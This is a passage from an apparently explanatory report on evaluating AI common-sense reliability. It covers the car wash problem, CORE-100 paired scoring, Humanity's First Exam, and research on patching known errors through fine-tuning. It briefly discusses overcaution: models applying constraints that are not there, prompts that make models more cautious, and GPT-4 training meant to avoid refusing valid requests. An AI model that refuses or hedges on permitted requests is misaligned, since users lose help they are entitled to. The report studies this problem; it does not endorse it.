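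The last column shows how much the models differ on questions like the one about the car wash. The ten models average 0.73, and on the question about having tires put on, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude from this that leading models haven't solved the car wash problem. That is true of GPT-5.4, but four of the ten models were right at least 96% of the time when a presence constraint applied. Nearly all of those four models' remaining errors came from applying a constraint that wasn't there.

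The models rank quite differently on CORE-100 than on Wu and colleagues' impossible requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided only 14.4% of Wu and colleagues' traps, placing tenth of twelve. GPT-5.4 came fourth on that test but ninth of ten on CORE-100. Choosing between two offered actions and objecting to a request are evidently different skills.

### Prompts and graders under paired scoring

Li and colleagues used the pairs to test whether prompts like Jo's improve a model's judgment or just make it more cautious. In their three main prompts, they told the model to think step by step, list the conditions that must hold, or break the goal into the steps and resources it requires. They tried each prompt on GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1.

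Only one of the twelve combinations clearly increased selectivity after a correction for the number of tests. That combination was breaking down the goal with DeepSeek R1, which raised selectivity by 0.04. Six estimates were negative. Having to list the necessary conditions hardly changed GPT-5.4's p_A but raised its p_R by 0.05, so the instruction would have looked harmless in a test without the Removed versions.

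A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most important object or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's p_A stayed about the same, but its p_R rose by 0.31, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Listing conditions had looked much better on HOB, where it raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten tries from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the scenarios in which a constraint applied, which the prompt was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. On the rewritten scenarios it rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. The prompt was meant to make the model more cautious but made it less so, although the overall result improved.

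GPT-5.4's results are harder to explain. On HOB, listing conditions helped it on both kinds of scenario, by 10.6 and 12.1 points. On CORE-100, it gained almost nothing on the Active versions, even though it had missed more than half of the presence constraints. The tests differ in scenarios, format and grading, and Li and colleagues can't say which of these caused the different results.

These results are compatible with Jo's, because they come from four other models and don't include the STAR prompt, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20. But they mean that Jo's gain on one question isn't enough to recommend STAR. It would also need testing on errands where walking is the right choice.

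The grader can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers under two sets of instructions. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, every grade was correct. When the instructions also described the constraint from the Active version, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed versions as wrong. A tester who included that description would conclude that a model was far too cautious even though it had answered well.

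### Limits of the study

The last column of the CORE-100 table is less precise than the others because it is based on only 16 presence scenarios. Claude drafted the texts, which are all in English. The models had to pick one of two actions, whereas a chatbot giving free-form advice could ask where the car is or recommend driving only if the car needs washing.

Li and colleagues accept that the viral question may have raised p_A by entering the models' training data. Paired scoring reduces this problem, because a model that had only learned to say "drive" would also say it in the Removed versions. Paired scoring doesn't help if a model was trained on pairs, because that would raise selectivity.

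The researchers left each provider's reasoning settings at their defaults and didn't test whether more reasoning improves selectivity. This matters because Horrocks found that the same OpenAI models often gave different answers with thinking switched on.

The CORE-100 answers were collected in July 2026, but several of the models were already old by then. DeepSeek R1 dates from early 2025, and Wu and colleagues' study from the same month as CORE-100 included successors to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The ten CORE-100 models include neither of the two that had passed SimpleBench's human baseline by September.

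## Humanity's First Exam

A model that answers the car wash question correctly on one try may get it wrong on the next, so a user can't judge from one score how far to rely on it. Humanity's First Exam measures reliability with 544 easy questions, more than half of them about pictures. Its main score depends on whether a model repeatedly answers groups of similar questions correctly. Kelly (2026) announced it for Google on November 24 in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that require expert knowledge.

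The test also covers newer models than CORE-100 or BrainBench, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### How Google built the test

Kelly and colleagues started with popular posts on X and Reddit that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. The mistakes fell into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and questions with a false premise. The researchers then gathered 500 trial questions from social media, published lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. Many of these required several skills at once, so a wrong answer didn't reveal which skill the model lacked. They sorted the questions by the skills required, which produced 23 narrower categories, such as counting objects and identifying colors.

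For the test itself, the researchers wrote new questions, which they call seeds. Each seed had to meet three requirements:

- It tests a single skill.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four tries. The five were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
- It passes three "virality" criteria. Simplicity means that the task and the mistake are easy to explain. Relatability means that people can solve it by common sense or by looking, without expertise. Shock value means that a failure looks absurd in a model that can do much harder things.

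A question met the second requirement if even one of its 20 answers, four from each model, was wrong. A question that every model had a 99% chance of answering correctly would still have had an 18% chance of meeting it. The test therefore probably includes some questions that models rarely miss, although choosing questions that models got wrong still lowers scores somewhat.

The researchers found 321 seeds that met all the requirements, and the final test has 136 families, each built from one seed. The other three questions in a family change the seed's wording, objects or layout but keep its logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

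In one published example, a model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those "in the forefront" that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Kelly and colleagues classify the neon sign question as color identification, but a model also has to read the words and find each third letter, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

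Google has published 112 of the questions and keeps the other 432 private. The families also give some protection against a fix that covers only one question, because the model would still have to answer the other three. But a family whose logic stays the same can't show whether a model repeats its habitual answer when the facts change, as the pairs in CORE-100 can.

### Why so few questions test common sense

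Only four of the 136 families test what Kelly and colleagues call commonsense and physical reasoning, which includes gravity and whether objects still exist when out of sight. Another two test reasoning about causes and hypothetical situations. These six families contain 24 questions, or 4% of the test. Thirteen families are labelled "constraint satisfaction", but they test whether a model obeys strict instructions about format or about what to leave out, rather than whether it notices a hidden constraint.

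The most likely reason Humanity's First Exam has few common-sense questions is that it kept only questions that at least one model on its panel failed. Many common-sense questions may have been dropped because all five models, including the small and cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered them correctly on every try. That would be good evidence of progress, since the researchers were looking for failures, but its strength depends on how many common-sense questions they tried. They may instead have written fewer of them, especially if the posts they started from were mostly about pictures and counting.

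The requirement to test a single skill may also have excluded questions like the car wash question, in which a model has to both notice a condition and give it enough weight.

Six question families are too few to measure common sense. Even if a model answered every question in all six correctly on every try, its true failure rate on families of this kind could be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The high scores on Humanity's First Exam are therefore mainly evidence of how well models look, count and follow instructions.

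Future versions of the exam may have a different balance of questions. Google is running a public competition on Kaggle, its website for data-science contests, that asks people to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the competition runs until December 15 and that the prizes are $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise. The entries will show what kinds of failure people can still find, but not how common those failures are.

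### Measuring ability and reliability

Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, meaning what it can do at its best, and hide its floor, meaning what it does every time. They compare the two with these measures:

- **pass@1** is the share of answers that are right on a single try.
- **pass@k** is the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k tries.
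- **pass^k** is the share of questions it answers correctly in all k tries.
- **Family pass@k** is the share of families it solves at least once.
- **Family pass^k** is the share of families in which it answers all four questions correctly in all k tries.

The test uses k = 4, so a family counts toward family pass^4 only if all 16 answers are right. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap.

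If a model has probability *p* of answering a particular question correctly, and each try is independent of the others, then for that question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k.

Two imaginary models show why one measure isn't enough. The first has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly. The second always answers the same 90% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest.

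| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every question | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A user who asked each question several times and took the most common answer would avoid most of the first model's errors but none of the second's.

Faisal reports that the researchers sampled six answers to each question. The measures need only four, but the extra answers make the estimate steadier. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k in 2024, estimate it by calculating how often four answers drawn at random from the sample would all be right. If a model gets five of its six answers right, a draw of four is perfect only when the wrong answer is one of the two left out, which happens a third of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% isn't a whole number of families out of 136, so Kelly and colleagues probably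 use this method too.

Their ceiling is a doubtful measure of ability because it rewards lucky guesses. A model that can't see the mugs clearly and picks three, four or five at random will give the right answer at least once in four tries 80% of the time. Its success rate on a whole family of four questions depends on what "at least once" means. It will almost always succeed if one right answer among the 16 is enough, but only 41% of the time if each question needs a right answer.

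The weakest model in the study solved only 18.6% of families on every try but about 98.7% at least once. It seems unlikely that the model had the ability to solve nearly all of them.

### Results for 18 models

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1, and all reached 100% on family pass@4. Their average fell to 85.8% when every answer had to be right.

Astra came first on family pass^4. In a later article, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. The table combines the scores Faisal reports with those in the paper.

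| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | not reported | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not reported | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | not reported | 18.6% |

With only 136 families, chance could move Astra's score by four or five points in either direction. Its lead of almost 12 points over Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked fifth, is too large for chance to explain. The three models ranked between them averaged 85.4%, and small differences in that part of the ranking mean little.

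Claude Fable 5.2's score is surprising because Claude Fable 5.1 led the SimpleBench leaderboard in September. A weakness with pictures could explain the score, since SimpleBench uses written questions. The makeup of the panel may also have contributed. Four of its five models came from Google and Anthropic, so the seeds may reflect those companies' weaknesses more than OpenAI's. If the two companies' newer models inherit some of these weaknesses, the test is a little harder for them.

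The 92.4% is the share of question families for which Astra got all 16 answers right. Astra got about one family in thirteen wrong at least once, but only about one answer in 45 was wrong. Rojas treats the figure as a share of questions when writing that the best model still gets roughly one easy question in thirteen wrong.

### Are the errors scattered or concentrated?

Combining the two kinds of score can show how a model's errors are distributed. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, whatever the question, it has about an 89% chance (0.97⁴) of answering one question correctly four times in a row and about a 61% chance (0.97¹⁶) of getting all 16 answers in a family right.

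The top five averaged 85.8%, far above 61%. For Astra, the same calculation gives 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, compared with its actual 92.4%. So the errors occur mostly in a small number of families, and the models are highly reliable on the others.

A further calculation shows how strongly Astra's errors cluster. On average, 2.2% of its answers are wrong, which is 0.35 wrong answers per 16. But 92.4% of families have none, so all the errors fall in the remaining 7.6%. That makes

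0.35 / 0.076 ≈ 4.6

wrong answers out of 16 in each failed family. If the errors were scattered at random, there would be about 1.2.

Two different explanations fit this average. Astra may always miss one question in each of these families, which would give four wrong answers out of 16. Its score is close to the 91.2% it would get if it always missed 12 of the 544 questions, each in a different family, and never missed any other. Alternatively, it may miss each of the four questions in about ten families some of the time.

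Astra's perfect family pass@4 score means there is no family that it always fails. The score rules out the first explanation only if the measure requires a right answer to each of the four questions.

Clustering also affects how often a model succeeds at long tasks it works through alone. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if the errors compound. If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step has a less than even chance of completing 23 steps correctly. But a model whose errors cluster will finish many such tasks and repeatedly fail those that include a step it finds hard. Its average accuracy therefore overstates the risk of failure on a typical task and understates it on tasks with a hard step.

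### How people compare

Google also gave the seed questions to people. Faisal reports that at least three of four raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. This check makes faulty questions less likely than in BrainBench, which had no human baseline. But the seeds are only a quarter of the test, and an unclear variant could make a model appear to fail a whole family.

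The best models' pass@1 scores of 96% to 98% are higher than the raters' average, so the test can't support a claim that leading models are worse than people at easy questions in general. The scores also don't establish that the models have better eyesight or more common sense, because people get bored and misclick, and the models' scores cover the variants as well as the seeds.

Raters gave every seed in the final set three or four right answers out of four. If the 90.8% average covers only those seeds, about 37% of them had one wrong answer. "Easy" here therefore means that most people, but not necessarily all, get a question right.

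The raters' score isn't comparable with Astra's 92.4%, because the raters answered each question only once. Asking the same person four times wouldn't be fair either, since people would remember their earlier answers and tend to repeat them. A better comparison would have people answer all four questions in a family, mixed in with others, and count how often they got the whole family right. If their errors were independent, raters with 90.8% accuracy would do this only 68% of the time. Their actual score would probably be higher, because people's errors also cluster on certain questions.

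### Consistency, sight and common sense

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path makes up 31% of all errors, and miscounting distinct objects another 23%. The visual share is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture, but models also got picture questions wrong about twice as often as written ones.

If the same proportions hold for Astra, about 0.6% of its answers were wrong for reasons unrelated to vision. This estimate is rough, because weaker models make more errors and so influence the proportions more. The 0.6% also covers all written tasks, from arithmetic to formatting, so only a small part of it could be common-sense errors.

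Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This would make sense if the mistake happens before the reasoning starts. A model converts a picture into numbers before it writes anything, and if those numbers don't record whether steam is rising from a mug, further reasoning can't recover that detail. The tokens that hide the spelling of "strawberry" cause a similar problem, but a model can write out the letters and count them more easily than it can write out everything in a picture.

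Other visual tests also make it hard to tell errors of perception from errors of reasoning. ARC puzzles show pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People score better than models on these puzzles. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) proposes that this gap, which many researchers have taken as a sign of better reasoning, comes mainly from perception, because the puzzles suit human eyesight. It points out that the same puzzle becomes much harder for people when they receive it as a string of symbols instead of a picture.

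A similar swap would help with Humanity's First Exam. A tester could replace the picture with a written description of where each mug stands and whether it is steaming, without giving any totals, and then ask the same question. A model that gets only the written version right has trouble interpreting the image, while one that gets both versions wrong has trouble with counting or with the instruction to leave out the steaming mugs.

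Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. For many of the visual errors, a lack of ability may be what causes the inconsistency. If a model processes a picture poorly, its answers will be guesses that vary from one try to the next. Training it to give the same answer every time would only make it consistently wrong on some questions.

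Inconsistency better describes errors on written questions, where the model receives all the information and reaches the right answer on some tries. Extra reasoning helps more with these errors. But the written questions on this test mostly concern rules, symbols and instructions. Only a few of its 136 families could produce an error like the one with the car wash, in which a model has all the information and still overlooks what the situation requires.

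## Training models on their known errors

A developer who hears about an error like the car wash one can change the system prompt, as Anthropic did for counting letters, or train the model on examples of the error. Companies seldom reveal when they have trained a model this way. Developers say openly that they collect failures, although Gary Smith was wrong that OpenAI's contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. To measure how much training on failures helps, we need experiments in which researchers chose the training examples themselves and then tested the model on other questions.

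### What developers have said

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also released Evals, a program for testing language models, with a public collection of tests. OpenAI said this would let anyone "report shortcomings in our models to help guide further improvements". It wrote that it also used Evals internally to find shortcomings and to check that new versions didn't get worse. It supplied ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong as an example for contributors.

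In its instructions for *Evals*, OpenAI told contributors that its staff "actively review these evals when considering improvements to upcoming models". It also reserved the right to use the submitted data to improve its product. This permits training on the questions but doesn't show that OpenAI did so. A company can instead keep a failed question to test its next model, and the question is a better test if that model hasn't trained on it. Many submissions may have had no effect. In *Prompt to review acceptance criteria for openai/evals PRs*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a user counted 462 open submissions and wrote that only a handful were getting any feedback.

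OpenAI was more specific about safety. It had more than 50 experts try to get harmful answers from GPT-4 and used their findings to improve the model. For example, it collected more data to train GPT-4 to refuse requests for help with making dangerous chemicals. To keep the model from refusing valid requests too, OpenAI applied its safety reward to both harmful and valid requests. A developer who trains a model to recommend driving to the car wash likewise needs to include errands for which it should recommend walking.

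Two OpenAI co-founders who have since left the company have described how tests influence training more generally. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever tried to explain why models do so well on tests but still make basic mistakes. He had heard that all the companies have teams building new reinforcement learning tasks. He said that "people take inspiration from the evals" when choosing these tasks because they want good scores at release, though he thought they did this inadvertently.

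Sutskever said this could explain a lot, and he connected it with a second problem, that models don't carry over enough of what they learn to other tasks. He described two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models resemble the first.

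*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) gives a reason to expect such training. A program can almost always check a benchmark's answers, so developers can easily build similar tasks for reinforcement learning or generate similar training examples. Karpathy wrote that teams "inevitably" do this, and added, "Training on the test set is a new art form." The remark is partly a joke, since he was describing training on material close to the test, not on the test questions themselves.

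Neither man named a company or gave an example, so their remarks are informed opinion and not evidence about any particular model. They were also talking about benchmarks, but a viral question with a one-word answer is just as easy to turn into training tasks.

Developers sometimes deny training for a particular test. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin: "we do not hill climb on svg art". Willison argues that a company that trained for his test would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles and notice if those drawings were much worse. This wouldn't expose a company that had trained on a wide range of animals and vehicles, but such a company might have repaired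 the weakness in general.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail a set of questions because its training included too few like them, or because it can't easily learn to answer them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart by giving the model a small dose of the questions it fails:

1. Train a model on an ordinary dataset.
2. Test it on new questions from that dataset and on a "challenge" set built to make it fail. The difference between the two scores is the gap.
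3. Continue training on a small number of challenge questions that aren't in the test. Stop when the score on a separate set of ordinary questions no longer improves.
4. Repeat both tests.

If the gap closes and the ordinary score stays high, the model could learn the task but its original training data lacked such examples. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model. If the ordinary score falls, the challenge set conflicts with the ordinary data, and the model may have learned a quirk of the challenge set.

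Liu and colleagues tried this on six challenge sets, with two small models for each. In five of the sets, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the sixth, it answers questions about a passage.

| Challenge set | What makes it hard | Gap after inoculation | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Almost closed | Stayed high |
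| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Almost closed | Stayed high |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Hardly changed | Stayed the same |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Hardly changed | Stayed the same |
| Numerical reasoning | Amounts to compare | Closed | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | About 60% closed | Fell |

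For the first two sets, one of the models, ESIM, closed over 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the number it had originally trained on.

Training on 100 examples completely closed ESIM's gap on the numerical questions, but the model almost certainly hadn't learned to compare amounts. In 35% of the questions, the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", and for 95% of those the correct answer is "neither". Three simple rules of this kind are enough to score over 80%. Similarly, the misleading sentence in Adversarial SQuAD always comes last, so the models probably learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage, which lowers their accuracy when that sentence contains the answer.

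These patches were detectable from the drop in the ordinary score but not from the challenge score, because the same procedure had produced the training and test questions and given them the same quirks. Liu and colleagues also warn that the method reveals little about a challenge set in which nearly all the answers are the same, because the model will just learn to give that answer. A set of errands that all require the car has this flaw.

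*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) later reported the third outcome on questions about tables: fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its answers to altered questions but worsened its answers on the original tests.

### HANS

The best-known early attempt to train away a known shortcut also used pairs of sentences. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models labelled a second sentence as following from the first whenever the first contained all its words. MNLI, the usual training set, encourages this shortcut because 2,158 of its examples support it and only 261 contradict it.

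To test this, the researchers built HANS, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 30 patterns. The second sentence follows from the first in only half of the patterns, but the four models they tested nearly always answered that it follows. BERT, the best of them, scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it.

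The researchers then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples of the same 30 patterns. Three of the four models now did very well on HANS. The fourth, called DA, can't take word order into account, and it still failed where the order matters. The effect on ordinary MNLI questions varied:

| Model | MNLI score, ordinary training | MNLI score, with HANS-like examples added |
|---|---|---|
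| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| DA | 72.4% | 66.0% |

So the same examples cost the two strongest models nothing and the two weakest several points.

To see how far the improvement extended, McCoy and colleagues left some patterns out of the training and tested BERT on those. It did well on some of them, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences from which the second sentence does follow, although before the extra training it had nearly always been right when the answer was "yes". The training still included passives from which the second sentence doesn't follow, so BERT, which used to answer "yes" too often, had probably learned to answer "no" to every passive.

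BERT also improved on another team's questions, which use different vocabulary and compare things ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"). The improvement was large for short sentences and modest for long ones. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) describes the improvement as limited to examples about as long as those in HANS, and recommends more varied training examples to avoid this limit.

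### Collecting errors and retraining

HANS repaired one shortcut that researchers had identified in advance. A developer could instead ask people to find any errors they can, train on those, and repeat. Nie, Williams and colleagues did this for three rounds in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). Paid writers saw a passage and tried to write a sentence that the current model would misjudge, and other people checked that the writer's answer was right. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the collected sentences and asked writers to fool that one. The tests from the three rounds, together called ANLI, contain only confirmed errors.

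The table shows how BERT did after training on different rounds. There are three possible answers, so guessing scores 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Ordinary MNLI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
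| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 85.6% |

Training on the first round's errors hardly helped with the later rounds. BERT did clearly better than guessing on a round only after it had trained on examples from that round. Its ordinary score fell by only about one point in total.

The rise from 0% to 44.2% overstates how much BERT improved. BERT scored 0% because the test consisted of questions it had got wrong, and almost any change to the model would have corrected some of its answers. RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 47.6% on the same questions without training on any of them. Many of the round 1 questions were evidently hard for BERT in particular.

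The low scores on later rounds also make the earlier training look less effective than it was. By round 2, writers were trying to fool a RoBERTa model that had already trained on round 1, so the test contains the errors that the earlier training had not removed. The rate at which writers' sentences produced confirmed errors is better evidence. It fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2, and was 8.6% in round 3, when the passages became more varied. Part of that drop came from the change to RoBERTa. The results fit what Marcus and Alexander both predicted for GPT-4, that errors would become rarer but people would still be able to find new ones.

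Nie and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote questions without trying to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) added one in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned people to write either ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages or questions meant to fool a model, and paid a bonus for each question that fooled it. They then trained models on equal numbers of each kind. The table shows the share of questions RoBERTa answered exactly right. The first two tests contain questions that people wrote to fool models, and the last two are ordinary reading tests.

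| RoBERTa's training questions | Earlier fooling questions | DROP | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had fooled BERT | 21.9% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 33.8% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 21.3% | 38.1% | 65.4% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 24.4% | 66.4% | 44.0% |

Training on errors made both RoBERTa and BERT better at questions designed to cause errors and worse at most others. On nine of 12 outside tests, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on errors, and on six of those nine the difference was over ten points.

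One reason may be that writers who want to fool a model avoid the kinds of questions it answers well. Of the test questions that had fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 among the same number of ordinary questions. Training only on questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model few easy examples. Including the failed attempts to fool BERT reduced the damage, as the table shows, and adding the original training questions often helped too.

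People share only the most absurd errors, so viral errors would make a very skewed training set on their own. They should do much less harm if they are mixed with a large amount of ordinary material.

### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used fine-tuning on examples, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta with 11 billion parameters.

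They used two tasks, each with a rule they could change:

- **Cards:** The model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values into an equation that equals 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test with the new rule, they counted as 11, 12 and 13.
- **Navigation:** The model follows directions through a city and chooses where to turn. During training, it answered with compass directions such as "northeast". In the test, it had to answer with relative directions such as "slightly left".

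The prompt always stated the rule. Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some fine-tuning to teach it the answer format. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer and returned the result to the model, which could then try again. The researchers ran each task with text alone and with pictures. The table shows scores under the new rule, measured as the share of hands solved for the cards and the share of individual steps that were right for navigation.

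| Task | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning on one rule made the model worse at the other in all four cases. One score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, a drop so large that the model was probably still answering with compass directions. Reinforcement learning improved the score in all four cases, so some of what the model learned carried over to the other rule. In the card game, the score rose by only about three points, and the model still failed 85% of the hands.

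Chu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes. This fits their results but is too broad as a general claim. They fine-tuned the model on a single rule, which gave it no reason to read the rule in the prompt. More varied fine-tuning can generalize well. In Nezhurina and colleagues' study, a model fine-tuned on a small set of unrelated worked solutions did well on a new problem about family relations. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap between the two methods partly to data, and tries to close it by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It notes that fairly small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

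Reinforcement learning doesn't always generalize either. The training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 raised its score on RoR-Bench's altered problems by only four points. The prompts in both of Chu and colleagues' tasks also stated the changed rule, whereas a user who asks about the car wash doesn't mention that the car has to be there. A model could therefore get better at following the rules in a prompt and still miss a requirement that the user leaves out.

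#### Higher scores without new learning

A rise in test scores after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the model learned something new. The training may only have brought out answers the model had already learned, as in the experiments with spurious rewards that the Olmo 3 team mentioned.

Chu and colleagues' experiment only partly avoids this problem. The model didn't see the second card rule in post-training, but people commonly play the game with kings worth 13, so the pretraining data may have included solved hands. That might help explain the three-point gain after reinforcement learning, but not why fine-tuning made the model so much worse.

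The same doubt would arise if a developer trained a model on questions about errands and it began to answer the car wash question correctly. Training a second copy with random rewards would help settle the doubt. If that copy improved just as much, the rewards for correct answers hadn't taught the model anything about errands.

### From small models to leading ones

BERT and ESIM are tiny by today's standards, and even the Llama model is small compared with leading models. Narrow training probably does less harm to leading models.

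Models with better pretraining seem to lose less accuracy when trained on known errors. Training on questions that had fooled BERT, instead of ordinary ones, lowered BERT's average score on Kaushik and colleagues' 12 outside tests by 9.8 points and RoBERTa's by 5.9. RoBERTa had been pretrained on more, and more varied, text. The HANS examples hurt only the weaker models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the leading models did about as well on new math problems as on published ones, while some smaller models did worse on the new ones.

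The second is that developers of leading models mix examples of a known error, such as questions about compass directions, into a far larger and more varied set. Post-training can still have side effects in a large model. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered GPT-4's exam performance unless the company worked to prevent it.

It is harder to predict how far a repair will extend. A leading model already has most of the knowledge that everyday questions require, so training it on a few hundred varied errands might be enough to make it use that knowledge more widely, as in the first outcome of inoculation. But large models can also learn narrowly. GPT-4o was a leading model when Conde and colleagues trained it to count r's, and it barely improved at counting a's. Sutskever also said that leading models generalize "dramatically worse than people", though he gave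 no measurements and much has changed in the year since.

Overcorrection is the result most likely to carry over to larger models, because it depends more on the training examples than on model size. If every example of an errand ends with driving, the rule "always drive" fits them all, and the training does no more to steer a more capable model away from it. OpenAI evidently expected this problem with GPT-4's refusals. The models' tendency toward caution on CORE-100 may be another case of overcorrection.

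ESIM needed 100 examples to stop making errors caused by the phrase "and true is true", but we can't infer from this how many examples about errands a leading model would need. The experiments used sentence pairs, reading questions, cards and street directions, and none of them required a model to notice an unstated condition in a request for advice. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, so outsiders can run this kind of experiment on at least some large commercial models. They could train one on questions about errands that do and don't require the car, then test it on questions about closed stores and sofas too heavy to carry.

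## How to build a test that separates a general repair from a patch

Outsiders usually can't retrain a company's model to check whether an error has been repaired. But they can compare a version from before the suspected fix with one from after it, using both the known question and new questions of the same kind. A general repair should raise both scores, while a patch should raise the score on the known question much more than the score on the new ones. Comparing the scores is simple, and most of the work is in preparing the test.

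### Defining the error and writing the questions

The tester should define the kind of error before looking at any model's answers, because someone who defines it afterwards can fit the definition to whatever the model happened to fail. For the car wash question, the definition might be that the user chooses between two ways of running an errand, and one of them leaves behind something the errand needs. This covers a question about a boat that needs repairs at a dock, but not one about a store that has already closed.

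Many tests lack an agreed definition of the ability they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

A narrow definition also prevents an average from hiding a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on good and harmful advice and measured how their behavior shifted. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven kinds of behavior didn't change, although two of the seven clearly shifted.

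The test questions should differ from the known question to varying degrees. A sibling is a new, unpublished question about a different situation with the same kind of hidden constraint.

| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
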